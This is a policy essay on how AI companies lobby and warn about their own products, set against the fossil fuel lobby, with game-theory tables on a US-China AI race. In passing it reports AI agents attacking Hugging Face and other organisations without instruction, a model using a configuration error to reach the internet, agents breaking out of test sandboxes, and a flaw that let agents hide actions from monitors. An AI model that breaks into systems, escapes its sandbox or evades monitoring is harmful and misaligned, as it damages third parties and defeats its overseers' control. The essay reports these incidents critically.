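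Some politicians also took the industry's money without adopting its position. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, whom the group supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

Leading the Future may have influenced legislators who received no money from it. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher AI rules, said before the election that members of both parties were scared of a repeat of Fairshake's campaign. That fear could stop a bill before any advertisement runs. The fear may be weaker now, because two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI will do society more harm than good. Meta has separately planned to put $65 million into state elections, where candidates attract less attention and the same amount of money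 has more effect.

### OpenAI's reversal and the White House accord

Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) noted that OpenAI and other leading developers had mostly stopped asking for regulation and were stressing growth and competition with China. OpenAI changed course on 9 September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. He asked Congress to act before it adjourned in December.

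Lehane also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature. Newsom signed two of them the same day, creating a framework for independent evaluators and auditors of AI systems. OpenAI said it had not endorsed some of the bills before and had reconsidered because AI had recently become much more capable. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that the company had previously lobbied against some of them.

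OpenAI had other reasons to reconsider. The public had just learned that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. In May, Lehane had said that AI companies could get "crushed by bad politics" if they did not share the wealth they created, according to Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI's support depends partly on public opinion and could weaken if people lose interest, though it doesn't prove that the new position was insincere.

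Critics close to the White House suspect that the companies want rules that protect their dominance by raising costs for smaller competitors, which would be a form of capture. OpenAI partly answers this criticism by asking Congress to regulate only the handful of companies with the most capable models and to leave start-ups alone. But a start-up would face the same costs once its models were as capable, and would have less money to pay them. OpenAI could also benefit more simply if Congress passed a national law that was weaker than the state laws and overrode them, because it would then have fewer obligations than it has now.

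Three weeks later, on 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each would monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and set up a board committee to oversee it all. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

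The accord does not name a common auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore choose a lenient evaluator and still keep its promise. Under the Obernolte and Trahan draft, auditors would need a licence, and a developer that broke the rules could have to pay $1 million a day. Six companies signed the voluntary version, but that is little evidence of whether they would accept the compulsory one. Still, having signed, they may find it harder to argue later that outside audits are unworkable.

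### How similar is this to the fossil fuel lobby?

Leading the Future fits the definition of organised opposition. Its donors fund a sustained effort to elect people who will prevent strict state rules, and it tried to end the career of a legislator who had written such a rule. The group formed in 2025, while California and New York were considering their laws, much as the Global Climate Coalition formed when limits on emissions became realistic.

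AI companies also have the money and political access that oil companies had. Their executives sign agreements with the president at the White House, and Lehane told Axios that the government needs AI systems as much as the companies need contracts and light regulation. We can't directly compare the amounts, because the best climate figures cover federal lobbying, while the AI figures cover election spending.

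Leading the Future's methods look different so far from those of the fossil fuel companies, which attacked the evidence that their product was dangerous. In its 2024 letter, OpenAI accepted that AI carries risks but disputed who should regulate them, and Leading the Future's advertisements often avoided the subject. Both approaches can delay a law, but attacking the evidence also damages the public's understanding of the science.

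The clearest difference is that a leading AI company has put tens of millions of dollars into electing people who want to regulate it. No large oil company did anything comparable for the 2009 climate bill, although some utilities lobbied for carbon limits they expected to benefit from.

Anthropic may also expect to gain from safety rules. It already had a safety plan like the ones SB 1047 would have required, so the bill would have added fairly little to its burden while forcing less careful competitors to catch up. People at Anthropic can sincerely want such rules and also benefit from them. But a developer can support a transparency law much more easily than a rule that lets officials stop the release of a profitable model. Anthropic asked for limits on California's power to act before harm occurred, and New York's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was dropped before Hochul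 signed the act. The companies might be less divided if a government seriously proposed letting officials block releases.

For now, the division helps supporters of regulation, who can point to a successful developer that considers the rules affordable. But opponents of a law only have to block it. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told reporters after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats will have 56 seats, so they will need at least four Republican votes, and then either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

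## What follows from AI companies warning about their own products?

The heads of several AI companies say publicly that the technology they sell could escape human control, and some have asked governments to help slow it down. This is unusual, because companies that produce a hazard normally have legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet. Oil companies, for example, played down in public what their own scientists told them about global warming.

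### From one sentence to a plan

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but did not commit its signatories to anything. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

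The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026, with 1,224 signatories from AI companies, according to Zvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing frontier development, in case the world needs them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

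Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, thought the letter was far too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately, and the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by promising better commutes. Zvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate and allowed people with different views of the danger to sign.

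In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

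Amodei wanted every frontier developer to let outside evaluators work in its offices with much the same access as employees. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and he wanted governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators even if its rivals did not.

Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

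Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his argument that companies already have good reasons to be careful, because customers don't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait.

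Zuckerberg's argument is strongest when the company or its customers would suffer the harm, as with the year 2000 bug. It is weaker when the victim is a third party, as Hugging Face was, or when the damage would be more than any company could pay for.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further and said that AI development should go "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). He put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that a few weeks earlier he had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, since a company could lose control of a model without the world ending. But Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for training, so it would probably lose sales in a slowdown. Huang is the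 closest of these executives to the oil companies' position, although one man's opinion is very different from a campaign to manufacture doubt.

### Sincere alarm

The simplest explanation for the warnings is that AI developers believe them. Developers work with new models months before the public does. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July letter as "Xerxes" wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

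Some of the people who gave warnings had little to gain. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an online copy of the list of signatories, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 stayed anonymous. Anonymous signatories get no publicity, and employees who own shares in their company could lose money if it slows down. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested.

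Sincere warnings should become more specific as evidence comes in, and these have. In 2023 the signatories named a danger without a date or a mechanism, whereas Amodei described a particular incident and what a worse one might look like within a year. He also said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones, so the extra time would have helped little.

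The signatures are weaker evidence than they appear of what people have seen inside the companies. In a rough tally that Zvi quotes, which used employee numbers from LinkedIn, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Anthropic attracts people who were already worried about AI, and some of them would probably have signed whatever they had seen at work. The people who signed could also be sincere in their concerns and still be wrong.

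### Warnings as a strategy

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that the warnings help the companies avoid regulation. Cigarette makers asked for more research into a harm that was already visible. According to Kayser-Bril, AI executives instead point to an enormous future harm, which makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and lets the executives claim that only they know how to control what they have built.

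As evidence, Kayser-Bril notes that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, and that none of them kept to it. He adds that official papers on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives planned all this in secret and thinks they more likely noticed that the message worked.

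This shows that the warnings may have been useful to companies, but not that companies gave them for that reason. The broken moratorium counts against Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed that letter. If the companies meant to distract governments from regulating them, they had little success. The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024, with rules on present-day uses such as hiring and extra duties for developers of the most capable models. In California, legislators who took the talk of catastrophe seriously wrote SB 1047, which OpenAI then opposed.

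A different suspicion is that the leading companies want a slowdown because they are ahead. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), critics say a slowdown could strengthen the largest developers just as others are trying to catch up. The revenue thresholds in the state laws may not fully protect small firms. According to the legal publication Lawfare, start-ups dispute that the thresholds spare them the cost of compliance.

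Anthropic's position on cheaper competitors adds to the suspicion. In July it did not sign an industry letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic gave security reasons and said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but a crackdown on distillation would also protect its sales.

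Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, thinks Amodei believes what he says but puts his commercial ambitions first. In his view, all the proposals in the September essay benefit Anthropic, and Amodei could revise them whenever they get in the company's way. Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", writes Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

AI companies can also use danger as advertising, which oil companies could not, because global warming gives customers no reason to buy more petrol. When Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, it was also telling customers how capable the model was. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing before the company sold shares to the public.

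That sale raised $81.3 billion on 19 November. Eleven days later Amodei published a second essay with stronger demands, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports. If the warnings had been meant only to sell the shares, he could have stopped after the sale.

### No company can brake alone

The signatories of the July letter wrote that worried people keep building AI because each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

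Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers, and both would be safer if both slowed down. OpenAI still does better by racing whatever Anthropic does, because racing lets it take Anthropic's customers if Anthropic slows down and keep its own if Anthropic races. Anthropic reasons in the same way, so they end up in a race that neither wanted.

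Each company might gladly slow down if it were sure that the other had done so, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Inspectors could then solve the problem by confirming that nobody is cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would cheat even if it knew that its rival was keeping the agreement, so there would also have to be a penalty.

Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking American competition law, even if their reason is safety. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. This obstacle exists for a good reason, because companies might propose the same agreement to protect their profits.

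### What the companies did

Companies that believe their own warnings would probably accept real losses when they find a danger. Companies that use warnings only as a strategy would probably avoid such losses and favour rules that mainly burden their rivals. Companies that are worried but trapped by competition would probably pause training only briefly after a shock and ask for rules that bind everyone.

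OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The table lists these and later pauses alongside the main releases. 9to5Mac, Hindustan Times, AFP, Reuters and Zvi, in *AI #196*, reported the releases.

| 2026 | Slowed or stopped | Released |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic: higher-risk training for several weeks | Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6 |
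| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| November | Anthropic: main training of its next flagship model, until at least January | OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 |

Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier looked "sort of paused" in mid-August, although no company had made a formal agreement. But Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in the first three days of September.

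OpenAI stopped training again that month after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

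OpenAI gave something up by pausing, but these pauses are weak evidence about its motives. It had lost control of its own agents and had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. A company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation would probably have stopped training too.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of sincerity, because Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. He said the company had moved dozens of engineers from work on model capabilities to safety and security, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime.

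The delay may also save money. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27 percent of that went on use that earned revenue, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. The rest covered costs such as training, research and free users. Slower training could therefore please shareholders, at least until a rival produces a better model.

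All of these pauses, including the six weeks Anthropic has announced, are short by Amodei's own standard. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

OpenAI's conduct in November also fits the idea that the companies are worried but won't stop alone. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity to coordinate a slowdown. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI published its own figures and asked other companies to do the same, but it had just released two new models.

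Competition probably explains the companies' conduct better than either sincerity or strategy alone. But this explanation is hard to test, because anyone who holds it can attribute every pause to sincerity and every release to rivals. It would help to know how the companies respond to a law that could block their releases. In November Amodei proposed that regulators should be able to block the release of a model that proves too dangerous. That is a clear change from 2024, when Anthropic asked California to narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred. If Congress takes up the idea, Anthropic's lobbyists will have to support it or oppose it.

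### Research behind closed doors

Much of the evidence that AI models can misbehave comes from the companies that make them. In a statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic said its research had shown that models can deceive their users and pursue goals in unintended ways, even after training that seemed harmless. It also asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans.

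Exxon's scientists published some of their climate research too, but the company's executives contradicted it in public, whereas Anthropic's executives repeat what their researchers find. Outsiders therefore learn about faults they might not have found themselves, and can sometimes look for the same faults in models they can download.

Outside AI researchers depend on AI companies far more than climate scientists depended on Exxon. Academics had reached much the same forecasts as Exxon without its help, so the public would have learned about global warming even if Exxon had published nothing. A university can't afford to train a frontier model, and it can't test one that a company keeps to itself. If the company withholds a result, there may be nobody else who can discover it.

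Incidents have come to light slowly. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. At the end of that month, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anthropic may just not have noticed the break-ins sooner, but that would be worrying for a different reason.

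In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models with some passages removed. There can be good reasons for this, since a full account of how a model avoided monitoring, for example, might help someone repeat it. But readers can't tell whether a passage was removed because it was dangerous or only because it was embarrassing.

Employees could share what they know if they were free to speak. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. California's SB 53 has since given whistleblowers some protection.

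Companies have also begun to let outsiders examine their systems. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous behaviour in AI, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

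### What advocates still have to win

Climate scientists and campaigners spent decades defending their evidence from attacks by fossil fuel companies. AI safety advocates can instead quote AI companies' own warnings, and an opponent who calls the danger science fiction has to explain why the people building the technology disagree. Advocates still have some persuading to do, because Huang puts the risk at zero, President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and OpenAI could go back to stressing growth, as it did in early 2025.

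A company can admit a danger and continue to create it, and nothing obliges it to act on its warning. Karpf makes this point about the evaluators embedded at Anthropic. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator whom Anthropic lets in has no such backing. Karpf adds that if evaluators earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

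According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has since started to admit evaluators in at least some form. In his November essay, Amodei accepted that voluntary measures are not enough and asked Congress to make evaluators, audits and risk assessments compulsory. Advocates can hold him to that position whatever his motives.

In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who wrote three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to slow down together and called such coordination probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They could only ask, because neither California's law nor New York's allows an official to slow the training of a model.

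## What does competition between nations add?

A US law that let officials slow the training of an AI model would have no force in China. Opponents of AI rules say that restraint in one country lets another take the lead, and many supporters of a slowdown want an international agreement for much the same reason. Astronomers have not faced this problem because searching for asteroids does not put a country behind its rivals.

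### Three kinds of shared protection

Economists call something a *public good* if everybody benefits from it, including people who did nothing to provide it. A stable climate is a public good, and so is a working defence against asteroids. Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also be the largest or the smallest single contribution. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions and X is the protection that everybody receives, the possibilities are:

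- best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ)
- total effort: X = x₁ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)

Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one capable country can do it for everyone and a second, weaker mission adds nothing. Limiting global warming depends on total effort, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link problem with a low-lying island whose landowners each build a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the owner who built it.

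In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) applied the same reasoning to countries. Polio is a weakest-link case because a single country where the virus still spreads can reinfect the rest.

In a best-shot problem, only the greatest effort counts, so everyone would like somebody else to make it. In a weakest-link problem, a person who does less than the others lowers the outcome for the whole group, including himself. Harrison and Hirshleifer therefore expected the most free-riding under best shot and the least under weakest link, and their experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed this.

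### How countries share the work on asteroids

Spending on asteroids appears to fit the pattern expected of a best-shot problem. Chevalier estimates that NASA and the European Space Agency account for the vast majority of the world's spending, and that other countries spend almost nothing. By her figures, Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, but it also has about half the income per person.

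NASA and the European Space Agency have worked together well. Europe spent roughly $398 million on Hera, a spacecraft launched in 2024 to examine the asteroid that NASA's DART spacecraft had hit, and NASA appointed American scientists to the mission. Each side benefited from the other's work without giving up anything a rival could exploit.

Astronomers also share their warnings. After the Chelyabinsk explosion in 2013, the UN General Assembly endorsed an International Asteroid Warning Network, in which observatories around the world pool their measurements. The network issues a warning when an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. Its first warning came in January 2025, for the asteroid 2024 YR4. The odds peaked at about 3 percent the following month, and then further observations ruled out a collision with Earth.

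Governments have agreed much less about what to do after a warning. In *Planetary Defence*, Byers and Boley (2023) write that high-level diplomacy on the subject is lacking and that governments have not agreed on who would assess the threat and choose the response. If the UN Security Council made the decision, any of its five permanent members could veto it. A deflection that fell short could also move the point of impact from one country to another. Cooperation on asteroids has been easy partly because nobody has yet had to choose how to respond to a threat.

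### When is AI a weakest-link problem?

Three things must be true for the least careful AI developer to set the level of safety for everyone, as people who worry about an AI race often assume it does. One developer's failure must be able to harm the whole world, as it could if a system escaped human control and spread. More careful developers must be unable to contain the damage. And the careless developer must be able to build a dangerous system, which most companies and countries today cannot do.

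Even then, the worst developer may matter most without being the only one who matters. Suppose three developers each have some independent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the chances are 1, 1 and 10 percent. These numbers are invented. The chance that at least one of them fails is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 11.8 percent

Halving the careless developer's risk lowers the total to 6.9 percent, while halving the risk of both careful developers lowers it only to 10.9 percent. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, uses the term "weaker link" for situations between total effort and the pure weakest link, and this is probably the better description of AI under the assumptions above.

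US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes nearly the opposite assumption. He argues that American AI laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He treats AI safety as a best-shot problem, in which the strongest developer protects the rest. This makes some sense for computer security, where a good model can find a flaw before an attacker does. But somebody still has to install the repair on every vulnerable machine, and attackers will look for machines without it. The best-shot view makes much less sense if the danger is that the strongest developer loses control of its own system.

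Many everyday harms from AI, such as fraud and deepfakes, are additive. A country that reduces them at home benefits whatever other countries do, so it has little reason to wait for a treaty.

The sea wall comparison also needs care because a country that neglects AI safety might get a more powerful system sooner than its rivals, while an islander who builds a low wall only saves a little money and gets flooded. The experiments that found little free-riding did not offer the player who contributed least a similar advantage. Barrett's book has a separate chapter on "mutual restraint", meaning agreements on what states ought not to do, and an AI slowdown would belong there.

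### Two payoff tables

A rivalry between two states, like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier, can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A small model with illustrative numbers shows how the two games differ.

States A and B each choose whether to show restraint or race to build more powerful AI. If both show restraint, each gets 10. A state that races alone gains a lead worth 4, and the other state loses 4. Any race also creates a danger that reduces each state's payoff by D. I assume the pure weakest link, so D is the same whether one state races or both do. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

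If the danger is low (D = 2), the payoffs are:

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 4 | 8, 8 |

Racing is better for A whatever B does. If B doesn't race, A gets 12 by racing instead of 10, and if B races, A gets 8 by racing instead of 4. The same is true for B, so both race and get 8, although both would have got 10 if neither had raced.

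If the danger is high (D = 6), they are:

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

A now prefers restraint if B also holds back, because its payoff is 10 rather than 8. If B races, A still does better by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

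The lead is worth 4 in both tables, and only the danger has changed. Once D is greater than 4, a state that races alone loses more from the danger than it gains from the lead. Higher danger also reduces how much trust the states need. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability q, restraint is A's better choice when q is greater than 4/D. A therefore has to be more than two-thirds sure that B will show restraint when D = 6, but only more than 20 percent sure when D = 20.

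Each government's choice depends on how much danger it believes there is. If A thinks D is 6 but B thinks it is 2, B will race, and A will race too if it realises that B will. Scientists who convince only one of the two governments may therefore change nothing. Both governments also have a reason to want the same evidence, since A gains when B learns that a race would endanger B.

The model understates the case for restraint because it assumes that one racer creates all the danger. Under that assumption, a state that is certain its rival will race should race too, even if it expects a catastrophe. In reality, a second racer probably adds to the danger, since each makes the other hurry. If the second racer adds more than 4, each state should hold back even when the other does not.

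States also lack a government above them that could punish cheating. Barrett (1999) writes that in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, this prevents them from achieving the collective good. States usually deal with each other many times, so the threat of later retaliation can discourage cheating. That threat would help less in an AI race if the winner gained a permanent advantage, because the loser might never get a chance to retaliate. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (Ruhr University Bochum, 2021) reports that Barrett later found that states struggle to enforce cooperation but coordinate fairly easily. The second table describes a coordination problem, so an agreement has a better chance if both governments are frightened.

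### Kyoto and the exempt countries

Opponents of climate policy made much the same argument about foreign rivals in 1997. That July, five months before governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed signing any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

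The Byrd-Hagel resolution was not binding, and some senators who voted for it, including John Kerry, wanted a climate treaty. But Kyoto set no limits for developing countries, so President Clinton had little hope of getting it through the Senate and never submitted it.

In September 1997 a group of business associations began an advertising campaign that cost about $13 million and used the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". It gave the public a reason to oppose the treaty that did not depend on doubting the science. The campaign can't explain the vote, which came earlier, but companies had already been lobbying on climate for years.

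The objection had some merit. China's emissions overtook those of the United States within about ten years, and Sekeris (2015), in *Tragedy of the Climate Commons*, also criticises Kyoto for leaving out the world's biggest polluters. But negotiators meant the treaty as a first step. In the Montreal Protocol ten years earlier, they had given developing countries extra time to comply, and those countries later did.

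Some critics of the exemption also opposed limits on developing countries. In October 1997 Exxon's Lee Raymond told an oil conference in Beijing that he hoped governments in the region would help the industry resist policies that could hold back economic growth. If all those governments had done so, no treaty could have met the Senate's condition.

### Would American restraint help China?

President Trump makes a similar case about AI. When he and President Xi Jinping discussed an alert system for AI incidents in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen two months later he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. ("SI"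 stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI.)

The argument that restraint is pointless if a rival carries on can be stronger for AI than it was for carbon. If Ohio burns less coal, the planet warms a little less than it otherwise would, even if China burns more. But if a careful American developer waits a year and a careless Chinese one reaches the same capability in that time, the wait may achieve nothing. It could even do harm, because a developer with a lead has time to stop and test its model at the critical moment, while one that is behind may feel that it can't stop. The first country to develop the capability may also gain a military advantage, which countries didn't expect from burning coal.

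This is a reason to avoid rules that cause long delays, but many proposed rules would not cause them. A developer can publish its safety plan or report an incident without delaying its next model by a year. To show that a rule would give China the lead, an opponent has to estimate the delay and compare it with the size of the American lead. Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry. If the American lead in models were that long, it would survive a few months of testing, but a country can be much closer in models than in the chips it trains them on.

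American progress also helps Chinese developers when they can copy it, either by distilling American models or by stealing them. An American developer that races ahead with poor security could speed up AI development in both countries.

The United States can also slow China directly. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. A government could combine such limits with safety rules at home. But China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chinese officials may also conclude from the limits that the United States talks about safety to stay ahead.

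A more basic reply is that no country wins a race to build an AI that people can't control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine" humanity controlling an AI a thousand times smarter than people. If he is right, building such a system first is worth very little, and the 4 in the payoff tables is too high.

The argument that AI rules would let China get ahead is strongest against a long American pause that other countries ignore. It is much weaker against audits and incident reports, and it supports an agreement with China at least as well as it supports a race. Opponents of the Kyoto Protocol could have demanded a better treaty, but many preferred none. Companies and politicians who mention China whenever somebody proposes an AI rule can be judged the same way, by whether they want an agreement with China or no rules at all.

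### Free riders on AI safety

Chevalier expects that if the United States and other rich countries pay for AI safety research, other countries may leave the funding to them. She worries more about costly limits on development, because if the United States accepted them, other countries might deliberately take more risk, especially poorer ones that would gain more from immediate growth.

These problems call for different responses. If Chinese developers use American safety research without paying for it, Americans lose little and may become safer. In a weakest-link problem, a careful country should want its rivals to copy its safety methods and might sensibly give them away. But some methods that make a model more reliable also make it more useful, so a company may be unwilling to share them. Limits on development differ from safety methods because a country that ignores them can take customers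 and the lead from a country that obeys them.

Poor countries can't take much advantage of American restraint by themselves, because training a frontier model requires huge numbers of advanced chips. For now, Chevalier's warning applies mainly to China and to any country that invites developers to escape other countries' rules.

Rich countries may not pay for much of this research anyway. When Chevalier wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president had cut spending on AI risk, but not on planetary defence, in the 2026 budgets.

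### Governments as military customers

Governments also want powerful AI for themselves. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Armies use AI to recognise objects in drone images, analyse intelligence and assess threats, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

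Competition between nations gives AI developers a kind of ally that oil companies did not have. Armed forces burn a lot of fuel, but they have no use for the carbon dioxide it produces. They do want AI that can plan and act faster than an enemy, and some of the same abilities make an uncontrolled system dangerous. Weapons laboratories had an interest in exaggerating the asteroid threat, whereas a defence ministry may have an interest in playing down the threat from AI, or in exempting its own systems from the rules.

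A government that depends on a few developers for its defence may find it harder to regulate them. This would be an unusual form of regulatory capture, because officials could sincerely believe they were protecting the country. But a military customer can also insist on reliability, and a commander has good reason to refuse a weapon that might ignore orders.

Military competition tempts armies to let machines make decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He said that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He expects deadly mistakes to keep happening until a catastrophic one forces everybody to reconsider. But he also said researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or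 prolong a war.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the two leaders reached this agreement in September 2026. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

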